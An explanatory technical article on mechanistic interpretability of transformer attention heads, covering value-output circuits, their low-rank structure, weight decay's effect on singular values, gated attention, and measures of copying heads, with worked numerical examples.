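# What attention heads write: value-output circuits and their low-rank structure

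## What an attention head reads, moves and writes

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and, at each position, scores every token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. They alternate between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately.

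An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices set how much a position attends to itself and to each position before it. The value and output matrices set what the head moves from the positions it attends to. Their product, the value-output (OV) matrix, determines what the head can add to the model's running state.

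This way of dividing up a head comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies networks' weights and internal activations to work out how they compute their outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic set it out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Their contribution was to use the algebra to reverse-engineer trained models, and they did not claim the algebra itself was new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still introduces transformers in much the same terms.

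### The residual stream

The embedding matrix W_E has one column per token in the vocabulary, so embedding a token means picking out its column, a vector of d_model numbers. In small models d_model is in the hundreds, and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. Every layer then takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. No layer overwrites the vector, so after L layers the stream at a position is

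x_L = x_0 + (the outputs of all attention layers up to L) + (the outputs of all MLP layers up to L),

as Barez and colleagues show by unrolling the layer-by-layer update. At the end the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token, multiplies the final vector. That gives the logits, the model's unnormalised scores for the next token. A softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns them into probabilities.

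When researchers say a component "reads from" the stream, they mean only that it multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix. When they say it "writes to" the stream, they mean only that it adds its output to that vector.

Since the stream is a sum and W_U is linear, the logits are a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum with one term for the original embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single head contributed directly to a prediction. The stream has no preferred axes, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single coordinate of a head's output therefore has no particular reason to mean anything, so people who study heads look at directions and subspaces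 instead.

### One head, step by step

Let x_j be the stream's column vector at position j, and let A_ij be the attention weight that position i gives to position j. The weights are never negative, and for each i they sum to 1. A head computes its output in three steps.

1. Compute a value vector at each source position: v_j = W_V x_j. The matrix W_V has d_head rows and d_model columns. Since d_head is often only 64 or 128, the value vector is a heavily compressed reading of the source.
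2. Add up the value vectors in proportion to the attention weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
3. Project the result back to full width: h(x)_i = W_O r_i. The matrix W_O has d_model rows and d_head columns.

A head with d_model = 3 and d_head = 1 is small enough to compute by hand. Let W_V be the row (1, 0, 2) and W_O the column (0, 1, 1). Two source positions hold the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the attending position gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The value of the first source is 1·1 + 0·0 + 2·0 = 1, and that of the second is 1·0 + 0·1 + 2·1 = 2. The weighted sum is 0.25·1 + 0.75·2 = 1.75. Multiplying W_O by this sum gives (0, 1.75, 1.75), which the head adds to the residual stream at the attending position.

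Once the attention weights are fixed, all three steps are linear, so one can substitute each into the next:

h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The product W_OV = W_O W_V has d_model rows and d_model columns. For the small head it is

```
        | 0  0  0 |
W_OV =  | 1  0  2 |
        | 1  0  2 |
```

We can check this by mixing the two sources first, which gives (0.25, 0.75, 0.75), and then applying this matrix. The second and third entries of the result are both 0.25 + 2·0.75 = 1.75, as before.

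Elhage and colleagues write the whole head as one expression, h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x, where x now stands for the vectors at all positions together. The tensor product ⊗ shows that the two operations act on different sides of that array. A mixes across positions, and W_O W_V acts on each position's vector separately. In this notation the three steps are Id ⊗ W_V, then A ⊗ Id, then Id ⊗ W_O, where the identity Id leaves its side unchanged. The rule (P ⊗ Q)(R ⊗ S) = PR ⊗ QS combines them into A ⊗ W_O W_V. This form is useful for analysis but impractical for running a model, because the product W_O W_V holds 589,824 numbers for the typical head in their toy models (d_model 768, d_head 64), while the two separate factors hold 98,304.

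One thing the analysis brings out is that value vectors are only a halfway stage. McCormick (2025), in a series of blog posts that rebuilds attention from merged matrices, takes over this point from the 2021 framework: keys, queries and values are intermediate results in applying two larger matrices of low rank. The small head shows why it matters. Double W_V to (2, 0, 4) and halve W_O to (0, 0.5, 0.5), and every value doubles while the head writes exactly what it wrote before. The individual numbers in a value vector thus depend on an arbitrary choice of scale and axes, and W_OV does not depend on it. (Some authors write token vectors as rows, among them Ferrando and colleagues and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). The product then appears as W_V W_O, but the operation is the same.)

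Textbook descriptions of attention have no separate W_O for each head. They stack the result vectors of all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Cut that matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head, and the two accounts agree:

[W_O^1 W_O^2 …] · (r^1 stacked on r^2 stacked on …) = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + …

Suppose a second small head has the result 3 and the output column (1, 0, 0). The stacked matrix has rows (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0), and multiplying it by (1.75, 3) gives (3, 1.75, 1.75), which is the sum of (0, 1.75, 1.75) and (3, 0, 0). Engineers prefer the stacked version because one big multiplication runs faster. Writing the output as a sum shows that heads in the same layer do not feed into one another. Each head still may not be a self-contained mechanism. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed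 the weights of a four-layer language model and found that the functional parts of its attention layers typically span several heads.

### Rank, eigenvalues, singular values and norms

The small head also serves for the linear algebra that people use to describe W_OV.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can output. The small head's W_OV is a 3 × 3 matrix, but its rank is 1 because everything the head writes is a multiple of (0, 1, 1). The rank of any head's W_OV is at most d_head. The line through (0, 1, 1) is the small head's write subspace, and the line through (1, 0, 2) is its read subspace. A source vector perpendicular to the read subspace, such as (2, 0, −1), has value 0, so the head writes nothing from it.

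A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix if the matrix maps some nonzero vector to λ times itself. Here W_OV maps (0, 1, 1) to (0, 2, 2), so 2 is an eigenvalue, and the other two are 0. A positive eigenvalue means that the head reads a certain direction at the source and writes more of the same direction at the destination, so researchers use eigenvalues to study copying. Eigenvalues take little compute to find, because W_O W_V has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the much smaller W_V W_O. For the small head, W_V W_O is the single number 1·0 + 0·1 + 2·1 = 2.

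Singular values measure strength, whether or not the output resembles the input. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each with a read direction and a write direction of length 1 and a singular value. The matrix maps each read direction to its write direction multiplied by the singular value. The small head has a single term, with read direction (1, 0, 2)/√5, write direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 and singular value √10, about 3.16. This is larger than the eigenvalue of 2 because the read and write directions are only partly aligned (the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.63, and 3.16 × 0.63 is about 2).

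The Frobenius norm measures the size of the whole matrix and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For W_OV it is √(1 + 4 + 1 + 4) = √10. The norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. W_OV has only one nonzero singular value, so its Frobenius norm equals that value.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

The attention weights come from the other pair of matrices, W_Q and W_K. The score for position i attending to position j is the dot product of the query W_Q x_i and the key W_K x_j, divided by √d_head, which equals x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d_head. A softmax over the positions up to i turns these scores into the weights A_ij. The only weight matrices in the score are W_Q and W_K, while W_OV contains only W_V and W_O. The head can therefore be described as a QK circuit, which determines the positions it attends to, and an OV circuit, which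 determines what it moves from them.

In the small example, changing the weights to 0.5 and 0.5 changes the write to (0, 1.5, 1.5), but the head can only write in the direction (0, 1, 1), whatever the weights are. In a head of ordinary width, the write can also change direction with the attention pattern, but it always stays within the write subspace that W_O fixes.

*Legible-by-Construction* (2026), which aims to make the value side of attention readable by design, treats the attention map as already legible, because anyone can plot it, and the OV half as opaque. That seems right for a single pattern on a single text, but the plot can mislead readers about what the head moved. The small head's weights are in the ratio 1 to 3, yet the two sources contribute 0.25 and 1.5 to the result, a ratio of 1 to 6, because the second source also has the larger value. Elhage and colleagues describe a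 more extreme case, in which a head with nothing to match puts its attention on a default token whose value vector is small, so the plot shows strong attention even though the head moves almost nothing.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify treating the circuits separately. Suppose we run a model on a text, record every head's attention pattern, and then run the model again with the recorded patterns in place of freshly computed ones. In a transformer without MLPs, and with layer normalisation set aside, the softmax inside attention is the only nonlinear step between tokens and logits. Freezing the patterns makes the softmax output constant, so the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. All the nonlinearity in such a model is therefore in the computation of its attention patterns. The linear function applies only to the text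 on which the patterns were recorded, because changing a word may change the patterns. In models with more than one layer, the patterns may also change because an earlier head writes something different into the residual stream.

### From tokens to logits

Linearity allows a step that the 2021 framework calls path expansion. Consider first a transformer with no layers at all. Its logits are W_U W_E t, where t is a vector with a 1 at the present token's place and 0 everywhere else. Such a model can learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Now put one attention layer in between. The stream carries the embedding plus what each head adds, so the map from tokens to logits is

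(Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

and multiplying out gives

Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E).

The product, with one factor for each stage of the model, is now a sum with one term for each path through the model. The first term is the direct path from the token's embedding to the unembedding, and each other term is a path through exactly one head. A second attention layer adds terms for paths that run through a head in each layer. The study of composition covers these paths.

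The matrix W_U W_OV W_E is the expanded OV circuit. It has a column for every source token and a row for every possible next token, and each entry is the amount by which full attention to the source token would change the next token's logit. For example, suppose the unembedding for the small head has the row (0, 1, 0) for one token and (1, 0, −1) for another. The head's write of (0, 1.75, 1.75) then raises the first token's logit by 1.75 and lowers the second's by 1.75.

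With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded matrix has about 2.5 billion entries for each head. Elhage and colleagues compared this kind of understanding to understanding a giant linear regression from its weights, where the algorithm is fully known but far too large for anyone to hold in mind. Researchers who train small attention-only models still start from the same matrix. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) does this for models that complete a sentence by choosing the correct one of two names.

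### Skip-trigrams and "keep in bay"

The QK circuit also has an expanded form, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, which gives the attention score between any two tokens. Together, the expanded QK and OV circuits let us read a one-layer model as a collection of rules about three tokens: an earlier source token, the current (destination) token, and a next token whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call these rules skip-trigrams because any amount of text may stand between the source and the destination. They found them by searching the two matrices for large entries. In one example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", the model raises the logit of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. Many of the rules they found involve copying, and others reflect quirks in how the tokeniser splits code and LaTeX.

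One matrix relates the source to the destination and the other relates the source to the output, so the weights do not store each rule separately. A head's effect on source a, destination b and output c has roughly the form f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c), where no factor contains both b and c. If a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", its QK circuit must let both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit must map "keep" to both "mind" and "bay". In an invented example, the attention weight on "keep" is 0.6 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and the OV entries are 3 for "mind" and 2 for "bay".

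| Present token | Added to the logit of "mind" | Added to the logit of "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| at | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The head raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" along with the phrases it should raise. With these numbers it even raises "mind" more than "bay" after "at", and no choice of weights would help, because the ratio between the two columns is the same in every row. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their one-layer models. They thought the model was probably still better off overall, but did not measure how much the errors hurt it.

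Other parts of a model can compensate for the error. The direct path can favour "mind" after "in", and another head may offset the first head's output. In a deeper model, the source vector holds more than the token "keep" because earlier layers have added context to it. But each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "keep" cannot contain anything about the "in" or "at" that comes later. This limit on what a head can move from an earlier position applies at every depth. An MLP layer after the head is better placed to correct the error because it receives both the head's write and the present token's own information. Elhage and colleagues expected larger models to partly mask such errors, but did not pursue the question further.

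### Biases, layer normalisation and MLPs

The equations so far omit three things that real models have. The easiest to restore are biases, the constant vectors that a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. If every vector has an extra coordinate equal to 1 and the matrix has the bias as an extra column, their product includes the bias. Because a head's attention weights sum to 1, a bias b on the value vectors adds the same vector, W_O b, to the output regardless of how the head distributes its attention.

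Layer normalisation rescales the stream's vector each time a layer reads it. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, the gains form a diagonal matrix, and the shift is a bias, so one can multiply all of these into W_V (and into W_Q and W_K) once and for all. Only the division remains. It involves one number σ_j for each position, and up to a constant the head's output becomes

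Σ_j (A_ij / σ_j) W_O W_V′ x_j

where W_V′ is the value matrix with the rest folded in. Normalisation thus changes how much each source counts, and W_O W_V′ still fixes the direction of its contribution. Ferrando and colleagues note that newer models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction and so leaves less to fold. The price of the whole manoeuvre is that σ_j varies from text to text and from layer to layer. Paths that pass through different normalisations are not on a common scale, and one cannot simply compare their sizes.

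No such trick exists for MLP layers, because a nonlinear function sits between their two matrices. Elhage and colleagues called their neglect of MLPs a major weakness of the work, and pointed out that these layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. This neglect mostly limits what the expanded matrix W_U W_OV W_E can describe. Beyond the first layer, a head reads a vector that earlier layers have altered, so W_E describes only part of its input. The head's output also reaches the logits partly through later MLPs, and W_U leaves out those routes. The expansion can still be used up to an MLP's input. If W_in is the MLP's first matrix, W_in W_OV W_E measures how strongly each token drives each neuron when the head attends to it. W_OV itself needs no correction, because the head always writes W_OV times the normalised vector it reads at the source, scaled by the attention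 weight.

Newer attention designs change how a model stores the value matrices. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses according to Barez and colleagues, several heads share one value matrix, but each has its own block of the output matrix. Those heads therefore read the same subspace but can write to different ones. DeepSeek-V2 and V3 use multi-head latent attention, which computes every head's values from one compressed vector.

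## What "low rank" means for a head's value-output matrix

Calling an attention head "low-rank" can mean either of two things. The first is that the architecture limits the rank of W_OV to d_head. In GPT-2 small, d_model is 768 and d_head is 64, so each head's W_OV is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64. The second is that training puts most of a head's strength into a few of those 64 directions. This is an empirical claim about the sizes of the singular values, and it may hold for only some models or heads.

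The limit applies even before training. A head with random weights almost certainly has rank exactly 64, so rank 64 in a trained head is not evidence of what it learned. The limit still matters because it means the head moves nothing from a subspace of at least 704 of the 768 dimensions. It applies to a single head, not to how much of the residual stream a whole layer writes into or to the rank of the updates added in fine-tuning.

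### One spectrum, several ranks

The smallest singular values of a trained matrix are rarely exactly zero, so its exact rank usually stays at d_head even when the spectrum is very uneven. Researchers therefore use softer measures of rank. The table defines four of them for singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … and applies each to a head with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1.

| Measure | Definition | Value for (4, 2, 1, 1) |
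|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i = σ_i / Σ σ_j | 3.4 |
| Stable rank | Σ σ_i² / σ₁² | 1.4 |
| Participation ratio | (Σ σ_i²)² / Σ σ_i⁴ | 1.8 |
| Energy threshold at 90% | smallest k for which the k largest σ_i² make up 90% of Σ σ_i² | 2 |

The effective rank uses each value's share of the sum of the singular values. These shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their entropy is about 1.21, so the effective rank is exp(1.21), or about 3.4. The other three measures use the squared singular values, 16, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 22. The stable rank is 22/16, the participation ratio is 22²/274, and the two largest squares make up 20/22, or 91%, of the sum of squares.

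The same head thus has a "rank" from 1.4 to 3.4, depending on the measure, and its exact rank is 4. Effective rank, stable rank and participation ratio would all equal k for a head with k equal nonzero singular values. They differ when the singular values are uneven because stable rank and participation ratio square them, which shrinks the contribution of the weak directions, while effective rank does not.

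Terminology also varies. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "effective rank" for the number of directions needed to reach an energy threshold. It reports a median of 70 out of 256 directions at 90% energy in Google's Gemma 3-4B. That figure describes the query-key product, so it isn't evidence of what heads write.

### Why W_V and W_O are not fixed individually

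All four measures apply to the product W_OV, and there is a good reason not to apply them to W_V or W_O alone. Take any invertible matrix M with d_head rows and columns, replace W_V by M W_V, and replace W_O by W_O M⁻¹. Then

(W_O M⁻¹)(M W_V) = W_O W_V

and the head writes exactly what it wrote before. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) puts this as a limit on identifiability: a head's behavior determines its value and output matrices only up to such an M.

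Doubling W_V and halving W_O, as with the small head earlier, is the simplest case. A general M can also change the relative lengths of value vectors and the angles between them. Suppose a head with d_head = 2 has the value vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1) at two source positions. If M multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10, the vectors become (0.3, 0) and (0, 10). The first goes from three times as long as the second to about 1/33 as long. An M that adds the second coordinate to the first turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. In both cases, W_O M⁻¹ undoes the change before anything reaches the residual stream.

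The following quantities are the same for every M:

- the product W_OV, with its rank, singular values and eigenvalues
- the read and write subspaces
- the vector W_OV x_j that the head writes from a given source at full attention.

These depend on M:

- the lengths and coordinates of value vectors, and the angles between them
- the singular values of W_V and of W_O taken separately
- the sizes of the gradients on W_V and W_O.

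So to find how much a source contributes, one should measure the length of W_OV x_j, not the length of the value vector. Gradients also depend on M, which matters when ranking heads by gradient size. If W_V doubles and W_O halves, the gradient on W_V halves and the gradient on W_O doubles, although the model computes the same function. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) makes this point about queries and keys and shows that the same rescaling works for values and outputs.

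*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) applies the argument to two earlier comparisons between heads. The first interpreted the singular values of products between different heads' key matrices as angles between subspaces, but these values depend on each head's inner coordinates unless the spanning vectors are first made orthonormal. The second used cosine similarities between vectors in the heads' inner spaces, which also depend on those coordinates. The subspaces themselves are safe to compare once they are expressed in the residual stream's coordinates.

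For ordinary multi-head attention, *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) identifies the largest group of weight changes that leave the output unchanged. This group contains one free invertible matrix per head for values and outputs, another for queries and keys, and reorderings of the heads. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) finds that this greatly restricts the invertible matrix for queries and keys, since it must now commute with the rotations. The matrix for values and outputs can still be any invertible matrix, because rotary embeddings don't rotate the values.

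*GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to learn rotations of the value space that make a model easier to quantise, that is, to store with fewer bits per number. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) notes that a dense change of coordinates that is exact in algebra can still alter results slightly once a computer rounds the new weights to its storage format.

### Weight decay as a penalty on singular values

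Weight decay is a standard part of training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss. For one head's value and output matrices the penalty is

(λ/2)(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and λ sets the strength. Unlike the head's output, this penalty does depend on M, so training can reduce it without changing what the head does.

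For the small head from the previous section, with W_V = (1, 0, 2) and W_O = (0, 1, 1), the squared norms are 5 and 2, so the penalty is 3.5λ. If we multiply W_V by c and divide W_O by c, the penalty becomes (λ/2)(5c² + 2/c²). This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives √10 λ, or about 3.16λ. The head's only nonzero singular value is √10, so the lowest penalty for this head is λ times its singular value.

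The same holds for any head. Let W_OV = U S Vᵀ be the singular value decomposition, with the write directions as columns of U, the read directions as columns of V, and the singular values on the diagonal of S. Then

Σ σ_i = tr(Uᵀ W_O W_V V) ≤ ‖W_O‖ ‖W_V‖ ≤ ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²)

The first inequality follows from Cauchy-Schwarz and the fact that multiplying by U or V cannot increase the norms. The second holds because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. Choosing W_O = U√S and W_V = √S Vᵀ makes both equalities, so the minimum penalty for a given product is λ Σ σ_i, where the sum of the singular values, Σ σ_i, is called the nuclear norm.

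A penalty on the sum of singular values pushes weak directions to exactly zero, while a penalty on the sum of their squares only shrinks them. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, show this in a simple linear network that learns to reproduce a target matrix under weight decay of strength λ. If the network is a product of two matrices, each target singular value s becomes s − λ, or 0 if s is at most λ. If it is a single matrix, s becomes s/(1 + λ). For a target with singular values (4, 2, 1, 1) and λ = 1, the factored network learns singular values (3, 1, 0, 0) and the single matrix learns (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5). The effective rank falls from 3.4 to about 1.8 in the factored network and stays at 3.4 in the single matrix.

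The bound on the penalty had long been known. What Kobayashi and colleagues add is that training reaches it, and reaches it early. Equality holds when W_Oᵀ W_O = W_V W_Vᵀ, so let D be the difference between the two sides. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss changes both sides by the same amount, and those changes cancel in D. Only the decay remains:

dD/dt = −2λD

so D shrinks as e^(−2λt), whatever the model is learning. They also prove that the local minima of the two penalised losses correspond, provided the product keeps to the rank its factors allow.

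Once a head reaches this balance, M can only be a rotation (possibly with a reflection). This fixes the lengths of the value vectors, but they still don't reliably show how much the head writes, because a value vector weights each read direction by √σ_i and the write weights it by σ_i.

### How much concentration training produces

Large models usually train with AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales the gradient separately for each weight and applies the decay outside that rescaling, so the cancellation in D is no longer exact. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore tested the prediction. In a two-layer transformer trained to recall pairs of tokens, D still shrank, and faster with stronger decay. In 125-million-parameter language models, stronger decay on the attention weights lowered the rank of both the query-key and the value-output products. In Meta's LLaMA 2 7B, the norms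 of the matching rows of W_V and columns of W_O were mostly close to equal, as balance requires. That suggests the penalty affected LLaMA 2, but balanced factors can have a product of any rank up to d_head, so the similar norms don't show how concentrated the spectra became.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) later found a much smaller effect at ordinary settings. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, they trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with various amounts of weight decay. In the OLMo-2 models, the query-key and value-output products were both near full rank (which here can only mean d_head) at the usual strength of 0.1. At a strength of 1.0, the rank of the query-key product had fallen by about half, while the value-output product was still close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the value-output rank barely changed at strengths up to 1.0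 but collapsed beyond that, and performance dropped significantly at the same point.

Both groups measured "pseudo rank", the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum, without squaring. The head with singular values (4, 2, 1, 1) needs all four, so it counts as full rank even though its stable rank is 1.4. For 64 singular values that fall in even steps from 64 to 1, the pseudo rank is 51 out of 64, or 80%, while the stable rank is about 22. Han and colleagues' result therefore rules out value-output matrices in which most singular values are near zero, but not those in which a minority of the singular values account for most of the sum of squares.

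I would not treat weight decay as the whole explanation for concentrated spectra either.

Trained attention weights show low-rank collapse and isolated large singular values. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* describes the origin of these features as poorly understood and derives such spectra from the statistics of the training task, but only for the query-key map of a single head on synthetic data. A comparable theory for value-output matrices would have to explain why weight decay affects them less.

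### Whether the bound costs performance

The best-known argument that narrow heads hurt a model is about attention patterns. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that a head can produce any pattern of positive attention weights over n tokens if its width is at least n and the token vectors are linearly independent. A narrower head cannot produce some patterns. Their counterexample is a head of width 1 with two tokens, represented by the numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0, so its scores for both tokens are 0 and it must attend to them equally, whatever the head's learned weights.

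This theorem involves only W_Q and W_K. A second theorem shows that a layer with wider heads can compute functions that no layer with the standard narrow heads can match. The second theorem also involves W_V and W_O, but its proof covers the case where the value-output products of the two layers have the same sum over heads, and in that case the difference comes from the query-key side. Neither theorem shows that the rank limit on W_OV lowers a model's performance.

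The experiments in the same work change all four matrices together. In BERT-Large, a 2018 language model from Google with d_model = 1,024, replacing 8 heads of width 128 with 32 heads of width 32 lowered the F1 score on the question-answering test SQuAD from 90.89 to 90.45 at the same parameter count. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports a much larger effect on a synthetic task where the model must infer a regression rule from examples in its input. Transformers failed unless the head width was nearly the width of the input. The explanation again concerns attention scores, because a narrow head cannot compute the plain dot product between two full vectors.

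Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, come closest to separating the two sides. They trained 0.6-billion-parameter models with different head widths in the full-attention layers, extended them to contexts of 262,144 tokens, and scored them on RULER, a set of tests that mostly require finding information in long texts. The scores are means over three runs, with standard deviations.

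| Query and key width | Value width | Query heads | RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 16 | 31.3 ± 7.8 |
| 256 | 256 | 8 | 35.5 ± 3.6 |
| 512 | 512 | 4 | 41.2 ± 5.9 |
| 512 | 128 | 8 | 37.8 ± 4.2 |
| 128 | 512 | 8 | 31.3 ± 2.6 |

Widening only the values from 128 to 512 raises the rank limit on W_OV fourfold, but it did not improve the score over the narrowest heads. Widening only the queries and keys improved it by about 6.5 points. Tokui and colleagues suggest that a head that cannot pick out the right position benefits little from more capacity to carry information from it. Wider values may help once the queries and keys are wide, since setting both widths to 512 gave the highest score, but the 3.4-point gain is smaller than the spread between runs. The head counts also differ between rows, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of value width.

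At 3 billion parameters, with one run per setting, the score rose from 35.9 at width 128 to 50.9 at width 512. Pretraining loss and the average on short-context tasks barely changed with width, so narrow heads seem to hurt mainly long-context retrieval. In all these models, the context is at least 512 times the head width, so being able to form every possible attention pattern is evidently not necessary in practice.

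Some of the benefit of width came from outside the attention matrices. When Tokui and colleagues froze W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O during the long-context stage, training the rest of the model improved the score by 7.35 points at width 512, 3.97 at width 256 and not at all at width 128. Training the four matrices as well added about two points at every width.

### A gate between value and output

Another way to test the bound is to change what happens between W_V and W_O. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, argue that a nonlinear step between the two would make the low-rank map W_OV more expressive. Their gate multiplies a head's mixed value vector r_i, coordinate by coordinate, by numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the stream at the attending position. With g_i for those numbers, the head writes

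W_O diag(g_i) W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

The comparison of gate positions used a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better.

| Change to the attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.026 |
| 16 more query heads (as many added parameters as the gate on r_i) | 5.953 |
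| Gate on r_i, one number per coordinate | 5.761 |
| Gate on r_i, one number per head | 5.792 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 5.820 |
| Gate after W_O | 6.017 |
| Fixed learned multipliers on r_i | 5.917 |

The gate clearly helps, but only when it comes before W_O. Qiu and colleagues take this as support for their explanation. But for any given g_i, the matrix W_O diag(g_i) W_V still has rank at most d_head, and the head still writes only into the column space of W_O. The gate instead makes the map from the source to what the head writes depend on the attending position.

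Two rows of the table are also evidence against the idea that a more expressive value-output map explains most of the gain. A gate with one number per head only rescales W_OV, yet it achieves almost 90% of the improvement. The fixed multipliers do not depend on the input, so one could absorb them into W_O and have an ordinary head. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain from these multipliers to nonlinearity, but the multipliers add none, so the gain must come from an effect on training or from chance variation between runs.

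Their other explanation, sparsity, seems stronger. Most gate values were close to 0, which lets a head write almost nothing at positions where its output would not be useful. Without a gate, a head can do this by attending mostly to a default token, as Elhage and colleagues described. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% with the gate, as expected if the gate replaces that workaround. A variant that kept every gate value above 0.5 did worse, with a perplexity of 5.900.

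A gate with one number per coordinate also rules out most choices of M. Mixing two coordinates before the gate and unmixing them afterwards can change the result, because the gate may scale them differently. M can still rescale coordinates, or reorder them if their gates are reordered too. The individual coordinates of a value vector therefore have a meaning in such a model that they lack in an ordinary one.

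### Shared and compressed value matrices

Grouped-query attention leaves each head's rank limit at d_head but reduces how many directions of the residual stream a layer's value matrices can read. In Qiu and colleagues' baseline, 32 query heads of width 128 share 4 value matrices, so those matrices can read at most 4 × 128 = 512 directions. If each head had its own value matrix, the limit would be 4,096 or d_model, whichever is smaller. Going from 4 to 8 key-value heads lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.979, though this also added key matrices and 50 million parameters.

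Sharing W_V also limits how the matrices can be re-expressed. All the heads in a group must use the same M, and each head's output matrix must absorb M⁻¹. Weight decay then acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on the product of W_V and the group's output matrices, stacked on top of one another, rather than on each head's W_OV separately.

Multi-head latent attention builds the value matrix itself from two factors. W_down produces the shared latent vector, of width d_c, and each head's own W_up expands it into that head's value. The head's value-output matrix becomes

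W_OV = W_O W_up W_down

and its rank is at most the smaller of d_head and d_c. If d_c is larger than d_head, the limit for a single head is the same as before. The heads of a layer can have different read subspaces, but all of these lie within the d_c directions that W_down reads. The purpose is to save memory, since the model can store the latent vector for each earlier token in place of every head's keys and values. Qasim and colleagues put the saving in DeepSeek-V2 at 93.3%.

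## Heads that copy or suppress the token they attend to

The rank of W_OV limits how many directions a head can write, but it does not determine how those directions relate to what the head read. The simplest relation is copying, in which attending to a token raises that token's own logit. A head suppresses a token if attending to it lowers that logit. The change in the token's logit is its diagonal entry in the expanded OV circuit M = W_U W_OV W_E, which has one column per source token.

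### Four measures of copying

M has billions of entries, so researchers want to summarize each head with one number. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of M. Each positive eigenvalue corresponds to a weighted combination of tokens that raises its own logits. The weights are usually a mix of positive and negative, for example positive on plural words and negative on singular words. Each group then raises the logits of its own members and lowers those of the other group. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many that are complex. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying by this measure, which matched what Elhage and colleagues saw when they read through the weights.

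The score Σλ_i / Σ|λ_i| summarizes the eigenvalues and runs from −1 to 1. As with W_OV, the nonzero eigenvalues are those of a much smaller matrix, here W_V W_E W_U W_O.

The other measures use the diagonal more directly. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and it also equals the sum of the eigenvalues. One can count how many diagonal entries are positive, or how often a token is among the k tokens whose logits it raises most. These measures can disagree, and a vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show it:

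```
       | -1  -2 |
M  =   |  3   5 |
```

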